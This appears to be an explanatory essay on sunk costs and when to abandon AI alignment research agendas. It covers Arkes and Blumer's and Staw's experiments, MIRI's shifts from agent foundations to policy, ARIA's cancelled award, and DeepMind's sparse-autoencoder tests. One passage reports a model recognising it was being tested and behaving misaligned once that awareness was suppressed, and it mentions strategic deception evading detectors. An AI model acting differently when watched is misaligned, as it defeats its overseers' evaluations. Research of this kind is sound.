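# Sunk Costs and the Decision to Persist with or Abandon an AI Alignment Research Agenda

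## What the sunk cost idea does and does not say about research

A sunk cost is time, money or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. In standard economic theory, such costs should play no part in a decision because they are the same whichever option a person picks. Only future costs and benefits can differ. People often let sunk costs influence their decisions anyway, which psychologists call the sunk cost effect. The related term escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it or is responsible for it.

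AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend for them, including systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. Much of the work is organised into research agendas, which are connected sets of questions and methods that a researcher or group pursues over years towards one goal. One example is agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and reasoning are. Another agenda centres on sparse autoencoders, tools that try to break a neural network's internal activity into separate, human-readable features. Such work can go on for years with little to show, and the field has no agreed measure of how much a theorem or a tool has helped. A researcher who has spent four years on an unproductive agenda must decide whether to continue, and colleagues may suspect that the time already spent is the reason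 for staying. The people involved seldom call this a "sunk cost". They talk about attachment, momentum or lost hope, and it is usually observers who apply the economic term.

Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021) define the error mathematically in *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*. An unbiased person continues as long as the expected payoff from continuing is above zero. A biased person feels quitting as a loss of λ times everything spent so far, where λ is the strength of the bias, and so continues even when the expected payoff is somewhat below zero. Their example is a slot machine that pays $10 with probability one third. The first round costs $3 and gains the player 33 cents on average, while the second costs $4 and loses 67 cents on average. A player with λ = 1/3 who has just lost $3 feels quitting as a loss of $1, which is worse than 67 cents, and plays again. A player who knows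 about the bias in advance expects to play that second round, calculates that the whole game loses 11 cents on average, and refuses to start. If research works the same way, the bias keeps some people in poor agendas too long, and others never try agendas that were worth a year of work because they expect to be unable to leave.

### Two founding experiments

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked college students to imagine being president of an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, another firm started selling a plane that was also invisible to radar, and was much faster and far more economical than the company's. Of 48 students asked whether to spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish the plane, 41 said yes. Another 60 students read a version in which the company had spent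 nothing on such a plane, and an employee suggested using its last $1 million of research money to develop one. The same superior rival was already on sale, and only 10 of these students said yes.

Arkes and Blumer saw that the second group might have rejected the plane because it was cheap rather than because it was hopeless, so they repeated that version with $10 million in place of $1 million. Again 10 of 60 said yes. But only the first group could get a $10 million plane for the last tenth of its price. Some of the 41 may have thought that a nearly finished project is cheap to finish, which is a fact about the future. A field experiment in the same paper avoids this problem because all the buyers held the same tickets to the same plays. A university theatre's box office randomly charged season-ticket buyers the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. Over the first half of the season, the full-price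 buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. In the second half, the groups no longer differed significantly.

A less famous result from the paper may matter more for research. Arkes and Blumer asked new groups to rate the aeroplane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. People whose company had already invested in the plane gave an average answer of 41, while the others gave 34. Anyone deciding whether to continue a research agenda has to make this kind of estimate and cannot look up the answer. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the inflated estimate encouraged people to keep investing or served to justify a decision they had already made. Teaching people about sunk costs did not help either. When students had to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, about a third picked the more expensive one over the one they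 expected to enjoy more. The share was much the same among students whose economics course had covered sunk costs that semester.

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, studied how responsibility for an earlier decision affects later funding. Business students played an executive of a company in decline and had to give $10 million of extra research funds to one of its two divisions. They then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Some learned that the division they had backed had kept losing money while the other recovered, and some learned the reverse. Other students read that somebody else had made the first choice. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), who used Staw's case materials, report his figures in *Escalation Bias*. Students who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) into their original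 division when it was failing and 46.0% (about $9 million) when it was doing well. The preference for the failing division was weaker among students who had not made the first choice.

Armstrong and colleagues also point out that the case did not contain enough information to settle which division deserved the money, so a sensible person could have defended either. Staw showed that responsibility changed what people chose, but not that they chose wrongly.

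Responsibility may matter because people want their past choices to look right. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022) suggest in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* that people adjust their tastes or beliefs until a past choice looks right, and then act on the adjusted version. A man who paid $100 for a basketball ticket drives through a snowstorm to use it and exaggerates to himself how much he likes basketball. The same man would not exercise a financial option at a further loss of $20 just because he had paid $100 for it, since no change of taste makes losing more money look wise. If this account is right, past choices should influence people most where a justification is easy to find. That seems to be the case in alignment research, where able people disagree about what progress looks like.

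Results of this kind have replicated unevenly. *Revisiting the psychology of waste* (2025) reproduced two of three scenarios from a later study by Arkes, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. Armstrong and colleagues, and Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) in the *Economics and Business Review*, found little or no escalation in tests built on Staw's case. The standard stories also do not seem to measure one stable trait. When 395 people answered sets of them, including the aeroplane story, *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) found only weak correlations between one story and another. So it would be rash to infer from the general effect that a particular researcher who has spent years on a stalled agenda is biased, because there can also be several good reasons to stay.

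### The forward-looking test

The sunk cost idea does supply a test, which is to compare what the next year of work is expected to yield in the current agenda with what the same year would yield elsewhere, and to choose the better option. The years already spent are not part of the comparison.

"Yield" has to include the position the researcher is in at the end of the year. Otherwise the test would rule out almost every change of field, because researchers often spend their first year in a new field learning it, which produces nothing by itself.

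The online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a folk version of the test from the blog Overcoming Bias: "pretend that you were magically teleported into your current situation." This is good advice, partly because it still takes into account what past work has produced. A researcher teleported into the middle of an agenda would have four years of results, knowledge of a certain kind of mathematics, and a student counting on her for a thesis topic. All of these came from the past, and all affect the coming year. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue on related grounds that responding to sunk costs is often rational, because past spending carries information, people are concerned for their reputations, and money and time are limited.

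### What the past can properly change

Past investment can provide information about whether to continue. In a 2007 version of their argument, quoted at length in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, McAfee and colleagues observe that when a given outlay fails to finish a project, the investor learns something about how much more is needed. Someone digging a tunnel of known length gets nearer the end with every metre, so past digging is a reason to continue. Someone drilling for oil in a field that may be dry has less reason to continue after each empty hole. The two cases differ in their hazard, meaning the chance of success in the next stretch of work given that none has come so far. The hazard rises in the tunnel and falls in the oil field. McAfee and colleagues conclude that the size of the past investment has no bearing on the decision only when the hazard is exactly constant. People arguing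 about a stalled alignment agenda often disagree about which case it resembles, and they cannot settle that by counting the years spent.

*Mnemonomics*, a paper on sunk costs and memory, argues that people forget why they began a project, so the amount they have already invested is a clue that their reasons were good. In the accompanying experiment, subjects grew less eager to finish as sunk costs rose when their memory was unconstrained, but more eager when the experimenters constrained it. A research group that keeps a written record of its reasons for starting a project has less need to judge those reasons by how much it has invested.

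Skills and tools are not wholly sunk. Expertise, half-built proofs and working software keep their value to the extent that the next project can use them. The same essay describes a parallel dispute in biology. Trivers proposed in 1972 that parents favour older offspring because they have invested more in them. Dawkins and Carlisle answered in 1976 that older offspring simply need less care from then on. An agenda close to a result likewise deserves credit for the work it no longer requires. Switching also has a retooling cost, the time and skill a researcher loses by moving to a new approach, which studies of scientists who changed topic have tried to measure. The greater this loss, the fewer switches are worth making. But a skill is a reason to stay only to the extent that the rival agenda can't use it, and a good grounding in probability theory, for example, is useful nearly everywhere.

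Promises and reputation also affect whether a group should continue a project. A group that drops its projects every year will have trouble finding collaborators, and a funder may reasonably ask whether its next plan will last. Across three experiments with 3,888 participants, *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found that people trust decision-makers who escalate their commitment, and that these decision-makers tend to be trustworthy. The philosopher Ryan Doody goes further and argues that it can be reasonable to continue a project because of what one has already put into it. He reasons that people choose teammates partly by whether a person's conduct over time makes sense, and that an abandoned project can expose shortcomings that would put them off.

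This last reason needs more care than the other two, because a reputation for steadiness helps the researcher who has it but helps the field only if the work is worth doing. Armstrong and colleagues make this point about managers, who may rationally continue a bad project to protect their own track records at the firm's expense.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, a researcher begins an agenda that she thinks has a 30% chance of being workable. If it is workable, breakthroughs arrive at an average rate of one every five years. If it is not, none ever do. Four years pass without a breakthrough.

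A workable agenda with this rate has a chance of e^(−0.8), about 45%, of producing nothing in four years. An unworkable one is certain to produce nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the agenda is workable after all:

0.3e^(−0.8) / (0.3e^(−0.8) + 0.7) ≈ 0.135 / 0.835 ≈ 16%

Her chance of a breakthrough in the coming year has also fallen, from about 5% at the outset to about 3%, as the hazard did in the oil field example.

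A rival agenda has a 20% chance of being workable and, if it is, would yield breakthroughs at a rate of 0.3 a year, but the researcher would need two years to retrain before she could contribute. Suppose alignment work will come too late to matter after T years. Her chance of at least one breakthrough is 0.16 × (1 − e^(−0.2T)) if she stays and 0.2 × (1 − e^(−0.3(T−2))) if she switches.

| Years left | Stay | Switch |
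|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 18% |
| 3 | 7% | 5% |

The two options break even at just under four years. (The sum counts only her own chance of success. It ignores exploration value, which is what an attempt teaches over and above its chance of succeeding directly, and it does not let her change her mind again later.)

The four barren years enter this calculation only as evidence, through the term e^(−0.8). Her lost salary and her disappointment are not part of it, so a newcomer with the same skills who had read her notebooks would arrive at the same 16%. But if she took the advice to ignore the past literally, she would still put the agenda at 30%, and with ten years left the formula would favor staying, by 26% to 18%. A biased estimate could also change the result. If she added to her 16% the seven points that separated Arkes and Blumer's two groups, staying would win the ten-year comparison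 by 20% to 18%. Nobody knows whether the bias would be that size in a researcher, but it would not need to be large to change her decision.

A short deadline can favour either staying or switching. Three years favour staying here because retooling would take two of them. But suppose the rival were a quicker long shot, with a 12% chance of being workable, a rate of 0.6 a year and six months of retooling. With ten years left she should stay, by 14% to 12%, and with three years left she should switch, by 9% to 7%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where agent foundations began, has cited short time in explaining its own change of course. Such an argument also needs an estimate of how soon each option could succeed and how long it would take to get started.

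## The case for stopping: MIRI and later changes of course

MIRI is an American nonprofit that has changed its main strategy several times since Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000. It first set out to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. MIRI (2024) later dated its focus on agent foundations to 2013 and its next big research push to 2017. MIRI's leaders had believed strongly in that push, but they ended it and publicly explained why.

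### Agent foundations and the 2017 programme

MIRI published its agent foundations agenda in 2014. Much of the work concerned "embedded agency", the problem of describing a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world and has to reason about itself. MIRI hoped to resolve basic confusions so that whoever later built advanced AI could understand the alignment problem clearly. It did not expect solutions to show directly how to build a safe system.

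The 2017 programme had the same purpose but a different method. Developers build most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors and produces a result that is hard to inspect. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that MIRI was seeking other low-level foundations, designed from the start to be transparent and possible to align. Staff tested their ideas in software, much of it written in Haskell, and MIRI kept the technical details private. Soares thought the work could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

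Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon." He also acknowledged that for the time being people would have to judge its progress mostly by abstract argument, with few demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

A year later, MIRI (2019) gave donors a mixed account. Soares had "a sense of steady progress" and felt less confused each week. He described noticing that order theory, a branch of mathematics about rankings, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. But he was disappointed by how much time he had spent sorting out his own concepts, and had expected more exciting results by then. He still believed the programme was on a productive track and that such results would come before too long. MIRI's research team was about to reach 20 people, and MIRI planned to add around ten more by the end of 2021. It expected its yearly budget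 to rise from about $6 million to $6.8 million.

Spending more on a disappointing project looks to an outsider like escalation of commitment. MIRI did not describe it that way, and Soares had a forward-looking reason to continue, which was that in this kind of research years can pass between sizeable results, which may then arrive close together. But a failing programme also produces quiet years. The 2019 report was useful because it contained a forecast. Soares had said that he expected better results reasonably soon, so another year without them counted against the programme, even though he had set no date and named no particular result.

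### Soares's argument in 2020

The following December, MIRI (2020) reported his view that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there.

He felt that the work was going too slowly, given how hard alignment seemed and how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, might arrive. Alignment research that succeeds after somebody has built AGI comes too late. He concluded that when work is slow enough, researchers do better to give it up and move to projects with a real chance of affecting how the first AGI systems are built.

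Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory and thought that somebody might rescue the projects by finding and correcting mistakes in how MIRI had carried them out. But MIRI argued that a rescue would take time away from looking for better plans. A remaining chance of success was therefore not enough to justify continuing.

Soares did not mention sunk costs, but his argument has the form of the forward-looking test. He used the three years of work already done only as evidence of how quickly the research was likely to progress over the next few. A shortage of money does not seem to have forced the decision, since donors had given MIRI about $6.4 million that year.

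The weak point in MIRI's case for stopping is that it had no replacement for the programme. It was "searching for plans", and it remained pessimistic about most of the proposals from others in the field. It was therefore leaving a programme with poor prospects for a search whose prospects nobody had estimated. This could still have been the right decision if the programme had almost no chance of succeeding in time, since even a speculative search would then be better. But the search faced the same deadline, and work on any plan it produced would start from scratch in 2021 or later. A short deadline can therefore also be a reason to stay, as with the invented researcher's retooling.

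Soares also could not tell why the programme had failed, and named mistakes in execution, the difficulty of the subject and flaws in the theory as possible causes. If the theory was wrong, trying to rescue the programme would be wasted effort, but if MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, a different team might succeed with it. Outsiders were in a poor position to try, because MIRI had published little of the work.

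Some of MIRI's staff left because it was moving away from work that particularly suited them. Others tried to rescue the 2017 projects, and a third group began new experiments. The leadership stopped putting its own main effort into the 2017 projects but didn't forbid anyone else to continue, which is a sensible way to stop when the cause of failure is unknown.

The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was "scaling back" the directions described in the 2018 update, which were those of the 2017 programme. MIRI's agent foundations work, which ran alongside that programme, continued. In a strategy update the same month, MIRI named two pieces of this work as the most interesting it had made public that year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that does not fix in advance where the agent ends and its environment begins. The other was infra-Bayesianism,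 which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed for reasoning in cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses a reasoner can consider. People sometimes mistake the scaling back for the end of MIRI's work on agent foundations, which is understandable because Soares himself had presented the 2017 programme as a new angle on the problem MIRI had always worked on.

### From research to policy

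The search for a better plan took years. When someone asked Yudkowsky in September 2021 how he would reassign the field's researchers if the choice were his, he first answered "I don't know" (*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*).

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 exploring options, talking to other groups and writing up its general views on AI risk. It supported both agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. Yearly spending fell from a high of $7.7 million in 2020 to a low of $5.4 million in 2022 (MIRI, 2024). *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* describes one of the new research attempts from this period, a small team that started in September 2022 and met Soares, its loose mentor, for one week in every six.

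In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive a few months earlier, announced that MIRI would now put policy and communications ahead of research. Its main objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better.

Bourgon also wrote that MIRI was a group of people with a shared concern and a loose set of shared intuitions, and that it should avoid building anything more into its identity. If an old MIRI belief or strategy proved wrong, he wrote, "we should just ditch the failed belief/strategy and move on." This norm is a reasonable defence against the effect of personal responsibility that Staw found, because an organisation that does not define itself by a research agenda has less to protect. But it does not help with the harder problem of recognising that a strategy has failed, and it could lead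 a group to drop a slow strategy too early.

Bourgon said MIRI shifted because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and had gained some hope in policy. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released in 2022 and 2023, were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll that most of MIRI's researchers answered, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years, less time than MIRI had already spent on agent foundations. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most-read page on *TIME* magazine's site for a week, and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

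This argument is more complete than the one from 2020 because it compares two courses of action. MIRI thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to work.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed, and MIRI printed the dissent in a footnote to the announcement. Thiergart accepted a short-term push for regulation but thought that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage over the medium and long term, and wanted it to hire more empirical researchers. Thiergart also wanted to shift its research towards safety standards and other work that regulators need, drawing partly on MIRI's experience in agent foundations. Thiergart thought technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies were more likely to have an effect within one to three years than a public campaign for substantial regulation.

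Much of this disagreement is about what MIRI's past work was still good for. Years of research had given its staff skills and a way of thinking about the problem. If those skills were useful only for a solution that would come too late, they were no reason to continue the research. Thiergart thought they could also help with regulation, in which case a communications campaign would leave some of MIRI's most valuable assets unused.

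In June 2024, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but rapid progress in AI had made them increasingly doubtful that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would raise its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided it was best to part ways.

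The announcement praised the team's "stellar work" and did not suggest that starting the team had been a mistake. In a discussion of the fundraiser that MIRI (2025) held the next year, an employee, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time". That view is consistent with ending the work, because a project can have been a good bet in 2013 and a poor one in 2024 if the time available has shrunk. Admiration for what the project produced has no bearing on what it will produce next.

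By the end of 2024 MIRI had extended its judgement to the whole field, writing that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster." Even so, MIRI (2025) told donors that it still supported a small amount of this research in-house.

### When someone else will do the work

Because of fast progress in AI, MIRI concluded that its research would come too late. In another case, a funder concluded that this progress would soon make some planned research unnecessary.

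The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, runs a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency intended to award £18 million to one non-profit to develop the machine-learning capabilities the programme needed. ARIA first paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but then cancelled the award.

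David Dalrymple, the programme director, explained why in a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for would "come online soon by default". A dedicated team was therefore worth much less than when the programme began. He already thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants.

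But Dalrymple had not considered that ARIA could cancel the selection so close to the closing date. "Honestly, it didn't occur to me", he said. He mentioned his doubts to a colleague on the programme and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Once Dalrymple saw that this was a real option, he quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the cancellation on a call.

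Dalrymple did not attribute his blind spot to sunk costs, and it may have had another cause, such as a feeling of obligation to the applicants. Either way, it differs from the bias in the airline experiment, where the students were asked whether to stop and decided to go on. Dalrymple already held the beliefs that made stopping sensible, but he had not asked himself whether to stop until someone who was not running the programme raised the question. This is a single anecdote, told by the man who made the decision and published by his employer, but it suggests an easy precaution.

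Most of the £18 million was still unspent, which made the decision easier. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 restatement of the programme's aims, reports that ARIA moved the money into open-source tools that AI agents can use to produce mathematically verified software and other designs. Ammann, by then the programme director, pointed to a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology software package without help, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The test gives some support to Dalrymple's forecast, but it does not show that every capability in the cancelled plan now exists.

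### When a simpler method does better

MIRI had to judge its progress largely by how its researchers felt about their own understanding. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internals of neural networks to explain what they do, could run a test instead.

The team had put much of its effort in 2024 into sparse autoencoders. Nobody has a list of the "true" features inside a language model, so the team could not directly check whether the autoencoders had found them. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that they tested whether the autoencoders were useful because of this uncertainty and the amount that they and the rest of the field had invested. It is much better to treat a large past investment as a reason to test an agenda than as a reason to continue it.

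They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's request, and compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 examples, using the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 9B model. They tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other datasets, some of which contained unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording designed to get a model to ignore its rules). They expected the sparse autoencoder to do better on these other datasets, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

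Instead, the linear probe did better. It scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A detector using one sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity. These scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar requests than probes on the original activity, apparently because the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

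The comparison was slightly unfair to the sparse autoencoders. They had helped the team notice that only the harmless training examples contained questions. The team corrected such differences before training the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned them. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could also detect such accidental patterns.

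Smith and colleagues changed direction partly because of other groups' negative results on related tasks, including removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. They did not think their own result was enough to justify the change. They made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept the tool for exploration and debugging. Like Soares, they could not say whether the flaws they had found were fundamental or fixable, but unlike him, they had an alternative that needed fewer resources and already worked better on their chosen task.

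The team then came to doubt its larger goal. Wiblin, host of the podcast *80,000 Hours*, said in his introduction to an interview recorded in July 2025 that the team's leader, Neel Nanda, now thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In December the team announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It was disappointed by its own and others' progress on that goal, and more capable models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested.

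The team later thought it had wasted time by measuring the wrong thing, which was how accurately a sparse autoencoder could reproduce a model's activity with few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would make the tool useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. A research group can therefore improve its scores steadily for months while learning little about whether to continue.

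The team's remedy is the proxy task, a test on today's models that tracks some longer-term goal. One example came from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first showed no misaligned behaviour because the model could tell it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Proxy tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that does well in testing because it catches explicit admissions, but then misses strategic deception.

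The team added a time limit for projects driven by curiosity. Researchers should set a period in advance (the team aims for two weeks, which it calls ambitious). When it ends, they should look for a proxy task that confirms their findings, preferably after talking to somebody outside the project. If they have no such task and still want to continue, they may extend the period once, again with a limit. They can try another approach to the same problem afterwards, and researchers in fields where experiments take longer can set longer periods.

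The team defended these rules by claiming that many researchers persist too long on unproductive work and few give up too soon. It based this claim on experience and offered no data. Its own document also describes a project that fits the rules poorly. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic supervised the project through MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. Christina Lu's team spent a month or two investigating what a model's "assistant" character is, without a clear goal, before finding a pattern of activity that seemed to correspond to it. Google DeepMind conceded that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start. It attributed the successes of Lindsey's own team at Anthropic to excellent judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. The rules would suit agent foundations even less well if MIRI was right that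 sizeable results in such work can be years apart.

When critics objected that it was just giving up, the team replied, "Maybe?" It still aimed to make AGI go well, but it had abandoned complete reverse-engineering, which it no longer thought necessary for that aim. It did not want everyone else to follow. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research the field needs, but they agreed that some of the field should keep doing it.

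## The case for persisting: slow ideas and the value of exploration

When Google DeepMind's team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks, it still wanted some people elsewhere to keep trying. MIRI also let staff who believed in the 2017 programme continue it. People who argue for persisting seldom cite the years already spent. They argue that years without results are weak evidence against an agenda in this kind of work, that people read too much into a failure, or that a field learns from those who persist even if most of them fail.

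### Progress that outsiders cannot see

A commenter on MIRI's 2024 announcement argued that people might solve technical alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years and perhaps much sooner. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever come up with an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared similar assumptions about what it consists of. Their failure was therefore weak evidence that the problem was out of reach.

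The commenter's main example came from physics. In the late 19th century, physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, because they took absolute rest for granted. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the final step, even after Einstein had published it. A problem can look impossible while everyone approaches it with the wrong concepts. Someone working on better concepts seems to be "doing some weird thing over there" until their finished work suddenly makes sense to everyone else.

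This changes how much a year without a breakthrough should count against an agenda. The invented researcher's 16% chance that her agenda is workable, after four such years, assumed that a workable agenda yields breakthroughs at a constant rate. Suppose instead that a breakthrough requires three steps that nobody else can see, each taking 20 months on average, so the average total is still five years. After four years without a breakthrough, the chance that her agenda is workable is now about 20%. More importantly, her chance of a breakthrough in the coming year has risen from 0.7% at the outset to about 5%, because if the agenda works, she has probably completed some of the steps.

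But the same assumption makes a long period without a breakthrough stronger evidence against her agenda. After ten years without one, the chance that the agenda is workable is about 2.6% if progress comes in hidden steps and 5.5% if breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate. Someone who defends an agenda by arguing that ideas mature slowly should be patient early on and lose confidence faster later.

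One weakness of the historical examples is that people remember the winners. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, makes a similar case for unpromising ideas, citing Copernicus's system, which at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's. A reader replied that plenty of garbage must have looked like garbage at first too, and asked whether the ideas that turned out well had any recognisable qualities at the time. Some of the missing failures belong to the same famous scientists, who had both talent and patience. Newton spent decades on alchemy, and Einstein spent about the last thirty years of his life on a unified field theory that never worked.

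The reader also pointed out that historians of science credit ideas that fail at their original purpose and later solve some other problem, but alignment researchers need to solve one particular problem soon. Another reader added that some famous problems turned out to have no solution, such as finding a general formula for solving fifth-degree equations using only arithmetic and roots. Persistence was still useful there in a sense, because the proof of impossibility gave everyone else a reason to stop looking.

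A researcher who works for years without feedback can also go further and further in the wrong direction. Einstein could check general relativity against a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. Theorists in agent foundations have had few such checks, and critics worry that their mathematics could become more elegant without becoming more useful.

### Keeping the assumptions after dropping the project

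The same commenter suspected that MIRI was too attached to its basic picture of the problem, and that it had concluded further efforts were doomed because efforts within that picture had failed. The commenter greatly admired the Sequences, the essays in which Yudkowsky set out much of this picture, but thought they got some fundamental things wrong.

This would be a kind of escalation of commitment, though the commenter did not use the term. It is easy to miss because MIRI gave up a programme with about 20 researchers, which seems to show that it ignored sunk costs. But its leaders had spent much longer developing the ideas behind the programme, and they used those ideas to judge whether anyone else was likely to succeed.

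Wei Dai, who had been arguing with MIRI about strategy since 2011, made a related criticism in the same discussion. In 2011 he had thought MIRI was overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI capabilities and alignment, and he now thought it was probably overconfident about how difficult alignment is. Yudkowsky had written that he no longer expected civilisation as it stands to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. Soares was less extreme. A participant quoted a passage in which he described alignment as a fairly normal scientific problem and said he was pessimistic because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts.

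These criticisms are a reason to trust MIRI's forecast less, but a weaker reason to think alignment is solvable within ten years, because knowing that MIRI was once too optimistic and may now be too pessimistic does not show what the right forecast is. The commenter also did not identify the mistaken assumptions, saying only that they would be hard to explain in a few sentences. Until somebody identifies them and builds an agenda without them, a researcher has no alternative whose prospects she can compare with those of her current work.

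### What a public stop discredits

When a well-known group stops, others may abandon work that the group never tried. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, made this argument in a comment on John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), a post about why the field had gone astray. She wrote that MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, so when it "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any such approach was doomed. She thinks any serious attempt at alignment needs what agent foundations set out to provide.

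Kosoy blamed many of MIRI's failures on MIRI itself. She acknowledged that it had made important progress, but described it as a poorly organised echo chamber with too little interest in earlier research. Asked which research she meant, she named learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. A group with the same broad goals might do better if it used them. She had seldom made these criticisms in public because MIRI had been paying her, although she stressed that it had never pressed her to keep quiet.

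Kosoy has her own research programme in this area, so she has an interest in the approach surviving. Supporters of almost any failed project can blame its execution. But Soares himself had named execution as one possible cause of the 2017 programme's failure, so Kosoy's explanation is not just a convenient excuse. The strongest evidence for her explanation would be a separate group using the neglected mathematics and getting further.

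Outsiders find it hard to judge between these explanations because MIRI published so little about the 2017 programme. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that, in some research areas, nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried or how it failed. Yudkowsky had pointed to some papers on corrigibility (getting an AI system to accept correction) that he considered failures, but the post's author knew of no detailed post-mortems. Other researchers must either risk repeating MIRI's mistakes or take its verdict on trust.

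Secrecy also reduces the exploration value of a failed project. The MIRI employee who praised the agent foundations team called another research push, in 2020 and 2021, "absolutely the right bet" even though it had produced essentially nothing. But such bets are worth placing partly because a failure should help the next group choose better, which it can't do if that group never learns what happened.

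Some people nevertheless give MIRI's verdict considerable weight, because its leaders had worked on the problem longer than almost anyone and still had money to spend on research when they turned away from it. That is reasonable for MIRI's own line of work, but the verdict is weaker evidence about theoretical approaches that began elsewhere and use different mathematics.

### A narrow test and a broad conclusion

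Google DeepMind published its experiment, so people could argue about what it had tested. One interpretability researcher objected that it was a poor test of whether sparse autoencoders find a model's concepts, because even a perfect list of concepts might not help a detector of harmful requests cope with unfamiliar data. On this view, the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they rely on a few meaningful concepts.

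A member of the team answered that the size of the gap still mattered. If autoencoders had found the right concepts, a detector built on them should have performed at least nearly as well as the linear probe. This is a fair reply, and the team had never based its decision on that experiment alone.

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso calls the wider field's turn against sparse autoencoders "an overcorrection". He describes people telling him that the method doesn't work and implying that he should find something else to do. He concedes that sparse autoencoders explain only about 80% of the variance in a model's activity, and that many of the features they find make no sense to people. But a good portion do make sense, and researchers can track what an autoencoder misses by adding an "error" term to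 their analysis. If that term turns out to matter for a behaviour, they know that the features have not explained it.

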